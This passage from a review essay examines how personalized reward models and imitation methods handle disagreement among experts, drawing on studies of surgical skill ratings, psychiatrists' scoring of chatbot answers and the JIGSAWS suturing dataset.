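These tests put the pooled reward at a disadvantage because Poddar and colleagues removed the chatbot answers on which all users agreed. When two users disagree about every pair, a single reward can be right only half the time. Where people mostly agree, as in the full pets data, there is much less to gain. The users were also artificial. For example, one kind always chose the answer with the higher helpfulness score, and another always chose the more honest one. The method can probably tolerate some human inconsistency, though, because it remained more accurate than the pooled reward when the researchers reversed a quarter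 of the answers it used to infer the code. When they reversed half, the answers held no information and the method's accuracy fell to that of the pooled reward.

The two forms of conditioning can be combined. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) starts with a base score that all users share and adds an adjustment computed from each user's inferred code.

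### Codes that carry nothing, and codes that belong to nobody

Training can produce a reward model that makes no use of the code, so the system learns an average reward for all users while appearing to personalise. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found this failure, known as posterior collapse, in variational preference learning. It suggests that collapse happens because noisy answers and complicated preferences make the code unstable during training, and because the reward model can often predict well enough from the text of the answers alone.

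The same work has a simple test for this, which is to reverse all of a person's answers, as if somebody with exactly opposite tastes had given them, and see whether the code changes. If it hardly changes, it carries no information about the person. A hospital could run this check on a surgeon's comparisons in minutes. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports a failure that is easier to notice. In two simulated tasks, one with a humanoid and one with a kitchen robot, the encoder began to output undefined numbers and training broke down.

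A working code can also take values that match no real person. Poddar and colleagues train the policy on codes drawn from the standard bell curve. If Surgeon A's code were −2 and Surgeon B's +2, about 68% of the draws would fall between −1 and +1, where there are no surgeons. The policy would then train mostly on techniques that the reward network had produced by interpolation.

### Letting the user pick a style

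Some methods let users choose a policy between those of the experts. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) starts from two sets of demonstrations with different priorities, generates a range of policies between them, and trains one diffusion model that takes the user's priorities as an input. This is useful when experts differ in how they balance speed against energy use, because every policy in between is a reasonable compromise.

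*PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey) shows the user a map of styles. One encoder learns which task a demonstration belongs to, and another places its style on a line or a square. Teachers label a few demonstrations from different tasks as similar in style, so that each point on the map represents roughly the same style in every task. The labelled demonstrations show the most extreme styles, which end up at the ends of the line or the corners of the square. The user clicks on a point, and the robot performs each task in that style.

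Nemlekar and colleagues ran three user studies. In the first, 14 people used a slider to set how far a robot arm stayed from them while it handed over a plate, placed a cup and poured coffee. With PECAN, they needed fewer attempts at the coffee task, which had no preview, than with an earlier style map, and 11 preferred PECAN. The second study compared clicking on a map of driving styles with answering questions about pairs of simulated drives. Ten people needed an average of 6.1 clicks or 7.2 questions, a difference that could easily be chance. In the third, ten new people first practised with each system for ten minutes, then needed 2.1 clicks or 3.9 questions per style, a statistically significant difference. Nine preferred clicking.

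The researchers assigned the target styles at random, so the studies measured how quickly people could reach a style, not whether they would choose a good one. The driving map's axes were speed and distance to other cars, and its training data included all four corners, one of which was fast and close. Nemlekar and colleagues give driving at 100 km/h and staying 10 feet from other cars as plausible preferences, but for two different users. A car that did both would be about a tenth of a second behind the car in front. A similar map for surgeons, with axes for heat and distance, would have a corner that combined heat with a distance of two millimetres.

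### Treating a different technique as lesser skill

Methods that weight experts by skill also learn something about each person, but they learn how far to trust the person instead of what the person was trying to do. Pan and colleagues, in *Imitating the Imperfect*, describe demonstrator i's recorded behaviour as

ρ_i = α_i ρ_optimal + (1 − α_i) ρ_suboptimal

where only the share α_i differs between demonstrators. To separate the two kinds of behaviour, the method trains a classifier to guess who produced each action, uses it to estimate which actions are optimal, re-estimates everyone's share, and repeats.

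In the main test, six simulated demonstrators had shares of optimal actions ranging from 10% to 90%. The method estimated these shares with an average error below 0.004, and its policies earned at least twice the reward of those from other methods that also had to learn from the mixed data. But the researchers made the data by mixing actions from a fully trained policy with actions from a half-trained one, so it matched the formula's assumption exactly.

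Suppose nine surgeons use A's technique and one uses B's, all equally well, and each supplies the same number of recordings. The formula allows only one good behaviour and one bad one, so the natural fit assigns A's technique to one and B's to the other. Nobody can tell from the recordings which is which. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check the labels on five recorded actions, and they flip all the labels if most of the five are wrong. If an engineer draws the five at random and the expert approves of both techniques, the majority's technique is labelled optimal about 99% of the time.

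The tenth surgeon then gets a skill level near zero. The reward for an action is −log(1 − f), where f is the estimated probability that the action is optimal. A typical action from the majority, with f at 0.99, gets a reward of 4.6, while one from the tenth surgeon, with f at 0.01, gets 0.01, so the system learns to avoid a sound technique because it is rare.

A safeguard in the method makes this worse. If everyone's estimated skill comes out nearly equal, the algorithm treats the run as a failure and restarts from new random guesses, even though nearly equal estimates would be correct for ten equally good surgeons.

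Kim and colleagues, in their work on learning without an optimal demonstrator, also describe differences as shortfalls from the optimum, but their method better protects a minority technique. Someone sets an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, and the method keeps every reward under which all demonstrators stay within their limits. If the tenth surgeon's limit is zero, the method rejects any reward that makes B's technique inferior, however many colleagues use A's. Rewards that make both techniques optimal can remain, but so can a useless reward that scores everything equally, so the engineer needs further rules to choose among them. The method also depends on reliable limits, and a hospital that could state them would already have separated skill from technique.

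### Whose style to run

Conditioning preserves the experts' techniques but doesn't determine which one to use. A passenger can choose a driving style by answering a few questions or clicking on a map, although the following distance also affects the people in the car ahead. A patient can't choose while under anaesthetic, and few patients could judge a dissection technique beforehand. The supervising surgeon could choose the style they know best, which would make the robot easier to supervise, but that style may not suit the patient, for instance if scar tissue blocks the usual route. Choosing by likely outcome would be better, but it requires records of how each technique turned out in similar patients, and none of these methods learns from such records.

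An engineer who leaves the question open will still end up using a default, most obviously a code of zero or the shared reward alone. Both tend to bring back the average of the experts.

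## Rating studies: how far surgeons and psychiatrists agree

Developers need judgements of quality to tell a different technique from lesser skill and to decide which technique a robot should copy. They usually get these judgements by asking experts to score recordings or answers on a fixed scale, and they normally average the scores if the experts differ. Studies of surgeons and psychiatrists show how much the experts differ, and sometimes why.

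### Scoring a surgeon

The most common scale for surgical skill is OSATS (Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills), and its main counterpart for robotic surgery is GEARS (Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills). A GEARS rater watches a video and scores six qualities from 1 to 5: depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, sensitivity to force, control of the robot, and autonomy. Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the evaluators* that written descriptions define scores of 1, 3 and 5, and the rater judges what lies in between.

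The scale doesn't rate the choice of instrument or route. Surgeon A, using a heated instrument, and Surgeon B, using cold scissors, could both score 28 out of 30. Two raters could agree on those scores and still disagree about which surgeon a robot should copy.

Other researchers replace general impressions with yes/no questions about one operation. In *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment using procedure-specific binary metrics*, Gómez Ruiz, Tou and colleagues (2022) used a list to record whether each of 129 steps and about 200 possible errors happened during surgery to remove part of the rectum.

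### What a reliability figure means

Inter-rater reliability measures how far raters agree when they score the same items. The simplest version is the share of scores that match, but raters also match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance. The correction can be large. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* summarises a study in which eight surgeons judged whether gallbladder operations had reached the "critical view of safety". In this view, the surgeon has cleared enough tissue, before cutting either one, to see that only the cystic duct and the cystic artery lead into the gallbladder. The surgeons agreed 93% of the time, but kappa was only 0.6. That would happen if, for example, two surgeons each found the view missing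 in 90% of videos. They would match 82% of the time by luck, so a match rate of 93% gives a kappa of 0.11/0.18 ≈ 0.61.

Many surgical studies report a correlation instead, which shows whether two raters put the videos in a similar order. It ignores a constant gap, so a rater who always gives three points less than a colleague still has a perfect correlation with that colleague. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) comes in several forms, and the one that matters most here does count such gaps:

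ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_rest)

V_items is the variance between items, V_raters is the variance that comes from some raters being stricter than others, and V_rest is the remaining variance. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

The ICC depends on the choice of videos as well as on the raters. Suppose two equally strict raters each make errors with a standard deviation of half a point. If the standard deviation of the surgeons' real skill is two points, the ICC is 0.94. If the videos show only good surgeons, whose skill has a standard deviation of half a point, the same raters get an ICC of 0.50.

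### From near-perfect to moderate agreement

That effect probably explains part of the drop in agreement between raters that Sirajudeen, Boal and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing*. Two raters trained together on ten videos of suturing at a practice bench, and their OSATS scores for those videos had a correlation of 0.95. On 20 videos of real prostate operations, mostly by highly skilled surgeons, the correlation fell to 0.78 for OSATS and 0.70 for a version of GEARS. Even on the bench videos, the raters' OSATS scores differed by an average of 2.1 points out of 30, slightly more than the two points the researchers had set as acceptable.

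Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained two colorectal surgeons until at least 80% of their scores matched. On the 20 study videos, the surgeons then matched on 94% of the yes/no items but only 49% of GEARS scores, so their agreement on GEARS in training did not carry over to new operations. But this gap exaggerates the advantage of yes/no items, because most errors don't happen in any one operation. Two raters who each ticked 25 of the roughly 200 possible errors at random would still match on about 78% of them.

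In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023), two experienced prostate surgeons scored 45 simulator videos with a five-item GEARS, after discussing practice videos until they agreed. Their reliability was 0.61, compared with 0.29 among 149 laypeople. One surgeon tended to score several points lower than the other, which could decide who passes a test with a fixed pass mark.

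High agreement doesn't prove that the scores measure skill. Laverty and colleagues sent 70 videos of gallbladder and hernia operations to a commercial service that trains people without surgical expertise to apply GEARS. The company reported reliability above 0.9. Yet in gallbladder surgery, trainees averaged 20.21 points and practising surgeons 20.25, and the averages for individual qualities were nearly all close to four out of five. Raters who give almost everyone a four will agree with each other, but their scores won't help anyone choose between surgeons.

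### Training raters to agree

Agreement after training shows that raters can apply a scale consistently, but not that they shared a standard beforehand or that the standard is right. In *Decoding surgical skill*, two senior surgeons trained until their ICC exceeded 0.75, and their scores became the labels for a model that predicts skill. Agreement was a condition for using the scores, so it is not evidence that surgeons in general would agree.

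The scale itself can also result from negotiation. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers prepared a trial of two operations for rectal cancer. They found 101 variations in how 16 expert surgeons performed the tasks, then ran four rounds of anonymous surveys, which produced consensus on 83 tasks. The resulting scale had a reliability of 0.88, and surgeons had to reach a minimum score to join the trial. This makes sense for a trial, which needs everyone to perform each operation in much the same way. But if the scale became a reward, a robot could lose points for a technique that some of the 16 experts used, because the others had not endorsed it.

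Some disagreements disappear once people talk. In *Using artificial intelligence to model expert panel diagnosis of cholecystitis severity*, Olsen, Goodman and colleagues (2025) asked three surgeons to grade inflammation in 319 gallbladder images on a five-step scale. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.76 and 0.83 for each pair, but all three gave the same grade in only 51% of cases. When they met to settle the rest, they mostly agreed about what they saw but differed over the wording of the scale. Grade 4 requires adhesions over "the majority of the gallbladder", which some took to mean half and others two thirds. A clearer definition fixes this kind of disagreement without requiring any surgeon to change how they operate.

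### What surgeons mean by "unsafe"

Adrales, Ardito and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-national, video-based qualitative study to refine training guidelines*, asked 11 expert surgeons to rate ten gallbladder operations of varying difficulty. Each surgeon marked six items per operation "safe" or "unsafe", covering how the operator held the gallbladder out of the way and whether they reached the critical view. Of the 660 ratings, 238 (36%) were "unsafe", and the distribution varied substantially between raters and between tasks.

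The surgeons had to explain every "unsafe" rating, and their explanations fell into three groups. Some said the operator never reached the critical view. Others said the operator completed the task safely but with less than optimal technique. The rest said the operator completed it safely but left a risk of a later complication. Some surgeons also commented that an operation could be safe without the critical view if unusual anatomy or severe disease made it impossible to see.

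A reward model trained on these labels would receive the same "unsafe" for a dangerous cut and for a technique the rater merely thought inferior. If most raters used heat, some might mark Surgeon B's cold scissors "unsafe" just because they think heat is better, and the model would learn that scissors are dangerous. The written explanations could prevent this, but only if developers keep them. Adrales and colleagues used the explanations to revise the instructions to raters. That should make the ratings more consistent, but it may also remove information about technique, depending on how the new instructions handle techniques that raters dislike.

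### A consensus map of where to cut

Experts can also judge places in the body instead of performances. Madani, Namazi and colleagues (2020) introduced GoNoGoNet in *Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance*. The network colours a video of gallbladder surgery to show a "Go" zone, where dissection is safe, and a "No-Go" zone, where it is dangerous. The Go zone lies near the lower edge of the gallbladder, and the No-Go zone lies deeper, towards the main ducts and vessels of the liver. Three surgeons marked the zones on frames from 290 videos to train the network, and a fourth reviewed their marks, according to the review *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*.

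Laplante, Namazi and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of an artificial intelligence platform*, then tested the network against a different panel. Six surgeons who perform many of these operations drew both zones freehand on 47 frames from 25 operations. The researchers combined the drawings into one consensus map according to how far the surgeons agreed on each pixel. They compared the network's zones with this map using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas and equals 1 for identical zones. The network scored 0.80 for the No-Go zone and 0.58 for the Go zone, and it found only about half the area the panel considered safe.

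To interpret 0.58, we need to know how closely the six surgeons' drawings matched each other, but the study's abstract doesn't report this. If two surgeons' Go zones typically overlapped at 0.6, the network would match the consensus about as well as surgeons match one another, but if they overlapped at 0.9, it would do much worse than a surgeon.

A consensus map also works poorly when surgeons use different techniques. Suppose three of the six surgeons work like Surgeon A and draw the Go zone to within five millimetres of the bile duct, while the other three work like Surgeon B and draw it to within two. Tissue three millimetres from the duct then gets three votes out of six. A rule that requires three votes allows it, which is dangerous with a heated instrument, and a rule that requires four forbids it, which is unnecessary with scissors. No voting threshold gives the right boundary for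 both instruments, but a separate map for each would.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) combined reliability statistics with interviews about why the experts disagreed. They wrote messages that a person with a mental health problem might send to a chatbot, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the person described it. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) produced 90 answers each.

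Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to practise with the scales and discuss differences. Each then scored all 360 answers on eight scales from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. In the table, Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed within items to the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among items.

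| Scale | ICC, single rater | Krippendorff's alpha | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
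| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.13 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) indicates poor agreement. Disagreement was also greater on some of the most dangerous topics. The researchers measured it as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 3 deviate by 0.44 on average, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 by 0.67. The average deviation was 0.60 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but modest.

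In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly content if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure because the person might close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see, and so wanted it to state its limits explicitly.

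The psychiatrists' different outlooks led them to disagree about boundaries. C gave high marks only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of answers a 2. A was satisfied if the answer didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. If A gave an answer a 4 and C gave it a 2, the average would be 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's judgment. The rubric defines a 3 as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still somewhat too directive.

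### How much of the disagreement is principled

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that neither better measurement nor more raters would resolve it. Some of the evidence for this is good, but several of the statistics show less than they seem to.

Differences in strictness alone can make alpha negative, so the negative alpha for boundaries does not mean that the psychiatrists reacted to the answers in opposite ways. If psychiatrist A gave every answer a 4 and psychiatrist C gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither rated any answer above another. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists tended weakly to rank the answers in the same direction. Judging from the published averages and reliabilities, removing the differences in strictness would raise the ICC only to about 0.3, which is still poor agreement.

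Strictness matters less if experts compare answers instead of scoring them, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer. With scores, strictness matters a great deal if each answer goes to just one rater, as happens when a developer divides up the work to save money. The reward model would then learn partly from which answers happened to go to C.

C gave 92% of all answers a 2 for boundaries. The researchers also report that C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A scored 4, so knowing A's score barely helps predict C's.

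More raters would help in one sense. If k raters score every answer, the reliability of their average is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.087, the average rating from three psychiatrists has a reliability of 0.22. Averaging 32 psychiatrists would raise it to 0.75, provided the added psychiatrists resemble the first three. That average would be stable, but it would reflect the mix of outlooks in the panel, so a panel with more psychiatrists like C would produce a different chatbot.

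Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores on the two harm scales to mean that C saw the most danger, but their rubric gives a 5 to answers with no foreseeable harm. C therefore saw the least danger, unless C misread the direction of the scale. C could coherently hold that the answers rarely do damage and rarely admit their limits, but the paper describes a different outlook.

Part of the disagreement over boundaries may come from the rubric, as it did with the gallbladder grades. A score of 2 means the answer has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. An answer that has no disclaimer, recommends a therapist and diagnoses nothing fits half of each description. Clearer wording would probably have brought the scores closer together, but A and C would still disagree on principle about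 whether a chatbot must say it is not a professional.

Missing information could account for some of the remaining disagreement. The psychiatrists saw one message and one answer, with no history or follow-up. B remarked that raters have to picture the person receiving the answer and may picture different people. If so, two psychiatrists with the same principles could give different scores. The effect might well be strongest for suicide, where the right answer depends on how isolated someone is and what help they can get. Jafari and colleagues instead suggest that the psychiatrists differ in their tolerance for risk, which also fits the scores.

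The study also had only one psychiatrist per outlook, so it can't separate the effect of outlook from other differences between the three, such as experience, which ranged from four to 13 years. Their prior views on whether AI belongs in therapy probably affected the scores too, as the researchers acknowledge. The psychiatrists might agree more if they thought a human colleague had written the same answers. A follow-up could test this by telling raters that a person wrote half of the answers.

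### Separating principle from noise

The most obvious sign of principled disagreement is that one rater scores higher than another more often than chance would explain. Random slips should put each of two raters above the other about equally often, but A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. This imbalance rules out pure carelessness but doesn't establish a principle, because some raters are simply strict, like the prostate surgeon who scored several points below a colleague after joint training. A difference that changes with the question is more informative. C was the strictest of the three raters on empathy and boundaries and the most lenient on harm, which general strictness can't explain.

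Consistency is a second sign that a rater is applying a principle rather than guessing. A rater who applies one should give nearly the same score to the same answer a month later. Jafari and colleagues could not check this because they showed each answer to each psychiatrist only once. Repeating even 40 of the 360 answers would have given a useful estimate, though a rater who gives almost everything a 2 will look consistent whether or not they read the answers.

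Stated reasons are the most useful sign, but people are good at finding reasons for what they have already done. Here, the researchers held the interviews after the ratings and used them to look for explanations of gaps they had already found. A reason is better evidence if it predicts something new, and C's rule about boundaries is specific enough to test. Since Jafari and colleagues released the answers and scores, anyone can check whether the few answers that C scored above 2 are the ones that told the user they came from an AI. An experiment could also add such a reminder to a random half of the answers. If the rule explains C's scores, the reminder should raise them sharply and barely change A's.

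Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their outlook before they start. Each score would then be labeled with the expert's outlook, which conditioning methods need as input. They also suggest sending the items experts disagree on most to a human, or making the system more cautious on them.

### Ratings and complications

Even a principled disagreement may have a right answer. C is wrong if C's disclaimers make isolated people give up on getting help, and A is wrong if A's leniency delays their treatment. We can find out only by tracking what happens to patients, not by analyzing scores.

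Laverty and colleagues cite two studies that connect surgeons' skill to patient outcomes. A 2013 study by Birkmeyer and colleagues linked skill to complications after weight-loss surgery. In a 2016 study by Hogg and colleagues, grades for technical performance predicted leaks after pancreatic surgery, independently of differences between patients. Scores from a good scale therefore carry some information about safety. But they measure how well a surgeon operates, and two surgeons with equally high scores may use different techniques. Mascagni and colleagues make a similar complaint about outcome statistics, which show that surgeons differ but not what they do differently.

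Skill in handling instruments may also be the wrong thing to grade. Mascagni and colleagues describe an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that traced 97% to a visual illusion, in which the surgeon mistook the main bile duct for the cystic duct, and only 3% to faulty technical skill. A surgeon with excellent depth perception and control of the robot could still cut the wrong duct. The critical view of safety is meant to prevent this mistake, but surgeons achieved it in only 9–16% of operations in the video audits that Mascagni and colleagues cite. A reward that treated its absence as unsafe would penalize most current operations, including many that went well.

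Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023), in *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, checked expert opinion against injuries by running GoNoGoNet on gallbladder videos. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports that the comparison covered 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Surgeons worked outside the Go zone more often in operations that ended in injury, which suggests that the zones reflect real risk. However, some of the movements that caused injuries fell inside the Go zone. With only 11 injuries, the comparison is too small to show whether the zones would suit one technique better than another.

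A direct comparison of techniques would have to be far larger. If Surgeon A's technique injured the duct in three operations per thousand and Surgeon B's in six, a trial would need about 7,800 operations with each technique to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large hospital networks have outcomes for that many patients, but they often lack a reliable account of the technique, because the surgeon dictates the operative report afterwards and it may not mention how close a hot instrument came to the duct. A video would help to show that.

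## Surgical recordings: what models learn from individual surgeons

Hospital records sometimes contain evidence of a surgeon's technique even when nobody filmed the operation. A small lymph node usually lies over the artery that supplies the gallbladder. Some experts advise surgeons to cut on the gallbladder side of this node, which keeps the instruments farther from the bile duct. If a pathologist finds the node attached to a removed gallbladder, the surgeon must have worked at least partly on the duct side.

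Wysocki, Murphy and Baade (2018), in *Inter-surgeon Variability in Cystic Artery Lymph Node Excision during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, studied how often 27 surgeons at an Australian hospital removed the cystic artery lymph node along with the gallbladder, across 2,332 operations. In 1,831 cases, pathologists noted whether the node was present, and they found it in 18.7% of those. Individual surgeons' rates ran from 0% to 50%, but the extremes are unreliable, since the 50% is one node in two specimens. Among the 13 surgeons with enough cases to analyse, the rate ranged from 9.0% to 29.4%, far more variation than chance would produce. The surgeon was the only explanatory variable in the final statistical model.

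The operation notes were too poor to show how difficult each case was, so differences between patients may account for some of the variation, though probably not much. In another study that Wysocki and colleagues cite, a single surgeon removed the node in 10.4% of 1,332 operations, and the rate didn't depend on the severity of the disease.

A high rate doesn't imply poor skill. Some surgeons free the node on purpose to find the artery beneath it. Others start on the duct side because reaching the artery before it branches is quicker. The study was too small to compare injuries, and it found no other literature supporting the advice to stay on the gallbladder side. This may therefore be a legitimate disagreement about how close to the bile duct to work, like the one between Surgeons A and B.

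These surgeons would be hard to tell apart by the node alone. Even distinguishing the surgeon with the highest rate from the one with the lowest, at odds of 20 to 1, would take about 20 operations. Wysocki and colleagues used old records partly because surgeons who knew about the count might look for the node and avoid it. Demonstrations recorded for a robot may have a similar problem, because the surgeons know they are being recorded and may follow standard technique more closely than usual.

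### Eight surgeons at a practice bench

Much of the research on learning from individual surgeons uses JIGSAWS, a public dataset from 2014. Eight surgeons practised suturing, knot tying and needle passing on a bench using the da Vinci, a robot steered from a console. Each surgeon attempted each task about five times. The 103 usable recordings last about three hours in total and include video, instrument movements, a label for every gesture and a skill score from 6 to 30.

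JIGSAWS also labels each surgeon as a novice, an intermediate or an expert. *Exploring the Limitations and Implications of the JIGSAWS Dataset for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Hendricks, Panoff and colleagues, 2024) points out that these labels reflect hours of experience with the robot, not performance. In suturing, the experts averaged 16.3 points, the novices 17.5 and the intermediates 25.1. The experts also came last in needle passing and came first only in knot tying.

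Only two experts supplied suturing recordings, five each, and one surgeon scored every recording. With two experts and one scorer, nobody can tell whether the experts sutured badly or in a way the scorer disliked.

### Known surgeons and unseen surgeons

Researchers test models on JIGSAWS in two ways. The known-surgeon test holds back one attempt by every surgeon and trains the model on their other attempts. The unseen-surgeon test holds back all attempts by one surgeon and trains the model on the other seven surgeons. Researchers repeat each test until they have held back every recording once.

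In an early study, *Machine Learning Approach for Skill Evaluation in Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, Fard, Ameri and colleagues (2016) classified suturing recordings as expert or novice using simple measures such as time, path length and smoothness. The best accuracy was 85.7% on surgeons included in the training data and 72.1% on a surgeon left out of it. The drop suggests that surgeons of equal expertise suture differently, because a model that had learned what experts share should lose little accuracy on a new surgeon. Fard and colleagues instead took it as a sign that such surgeons suture alike.

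Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues explained in *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier* (September 2026) how a model can pass the known-surgeon test without learning anything about skill. Each surgeon has the same experience label in every recording, and every surgeon in the test also appears in the training data. A model can therefore identify the surgeon, perhaps from tempo, instrument handling or the arrangement of the scene, and output the label it learned for that surgeon.

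All 12 versions of Rezaei and colleagues' own model scored 100% on known surgeons in all three tasks. On unseen surgeons, they scored between 75.0% and 97.3%. The best version averaged 96.9%, which is probably somewhat too high, because Rezaei and colleagues picked it after seeing the test results. Nine of the 12 versions scored exactly 75.0% or 87.5% on each task, as one would expect if a model got everything right for six or seven of the eight surgeons and everything wrong for the rest.

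This doesn't prove that the models recognised surgeons. A simple check would be to randomly assign the three experience labels to the eight surgeons and retrain. If accuracy on known surgeons stayed near 100%, the test would be measuring recognition.

The same problem can arise when a model predicts skill scores, which vary between attempts but tend to be similar for the same person. *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery* (Hu, Ranne and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models on suturing. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual scores. A recurrent network carries information forward from one moment to the next, and a transformer compares all the moments in a short window.

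| Input | Type of model | Known surgeons | Unseen surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Image network | 0.898 | 0.568 |
| Video | Recurrent | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| Video | Transformer | 0.821 | 0.635 |
| Motion | Recurrent | 0.642 | 0.612 |
| Motion | Transformer | 0.560 | −0.013 |
| Video and motion | Recurrent | 0.857 | 0.671 |
| Video and motion | Transformer | 0.808 | 0.654 |

The model that ranks first of seven on known surgeons ranks sixth on unseen ones, so a developer who ran only the easier test would have chosen badly. The recurrent video model did almost as well on unseen surgeons as on known ones, so a drop isn't inevitable. But with only eight surgeons, one unusual surgeon can change these figures a great deal.

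### What a learned skill score rewards

If a robot's reward is a skill score learned from a few experts, the robot may earn points simply for resembling those experts. If each surgeon has a one-half probability of having some habit unrelated to skill, such as turning the wrist a certain way between stitches, the chance that this habit perfectly separates two experts from six other surgeons is 2 in 256, or 1 in 128. If a network can detect 1,000 independent habits like this, about eight will look like perfect signs of expertise.

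In a dataset of gallbladder operations, the two experts might both use Surgeon A's heated instrument. The score could then treat heat as a sign of skill and mark down Surgeon B for using scissors, however well B's patients did. The unseen-surgeon test gives only partial protection. If it holds back one of the two experts, the model has only the other to learn from. If the model succeeds, the two experts have something in common, but that could be skill or having had the same teacher. A stricter test would hold back a technique by training on surgeons who use heat and testing on equally good surgeons who use scissors.

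Resemblance would be a fair measure if good surgeons worked alike. Hu and colleagues found that models trained on the lowest-scoring recordings did worst on other recordings, while models trained on higher-scoring ones often did better. They suggest that skilled suturing is more consistent. That is plausible for four stitches on a bench, where surgeons have little to disagree about, but the variation in the lymph node study makes it less plausible for a whole operation.

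When a surgeon pulled the needle through, the score from Hu and colleagues' motion model often rose while the score from their video model fell. They think this is because the movement looked smooth, but the video also showed the tissue stretching. A reward computed from instrument positions alone could encourage pulls that stretch the tissue.

More people would make coincidences much rarer. Funke, Bodenstedt and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark for video-based laparoscopic skill analysis and assessment*, released 1,270 videos of 70 people doing four exercises in a training box. Their standard test uses only people the model was not trained on. However, 58 of the 70 were medical students, so the videos show people learning a technique more than experts disagreeing about one. Funke and colleagues also removed recordings in which someone tried to tie a knot without the proper technique. That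 is sensible for students, but the same filter could remove a legitimate technique from a dataset of experts.

### The privacy cost of conditioning

Recognising the surgeon undermines a test of skill, but conditioning requires it because the model must follow a particular surgeon's technique. Zhan and Moore (2025) tried this in *Agentic Surgical AI*, using the JIGSAWS suturing recordings. Their model reconstructs a damaged sequence of five gestures using the video, the task name and a code for the surgeon. They compared three kinds of code. One was a list of numbers learned for each surgeon. A language model produced the other two from a short description, either "Surgeon ID: 3" or the same words followed by the surgeon's average skill score.

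The richer codes gave slightly better predictions. The model predicted the right gesture 82.4% of the time with the plain code, 83.3% with the described ID and 83.9% with the ID and skill score. All three versions had a code, so the comparison doesn't show how much knowing the surgeon helped.

To measure privacy risk, Zhan and Moore trained a classifier to distinguish the codes used in training from synthetic ones. It scored 0.469 for the plain codes and 1.000 for both kinds of described code, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Precision, the share of codes flagged as real that were real, was 0% for the plain codes, 50% for the described ID, and 99.8% for the described ID with the skill score added.

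This is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. The classifier never had to identify a surgeon, and a language model's encoding of a sentence may differ from a synthetic code no matter whom the sentence describes. The published figures for the first two kinds of code would also fit a test on as few as 18 codes, only two of them real. The low score for plain codes doesn't make them private either. Zhan and Moore think those codes were probably just noisy, and anyone with the list matching codes to surgeons can identify the surgeons.

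The recordings may be a bigger privacy risk than the codes. If a model can recognise a surgeon from tempo and handling, as Rezaei and colleagues argue, deleting the names from videos doesn't make them anonymous. Someone with a few named recordings of the same surgeon could look for a match.

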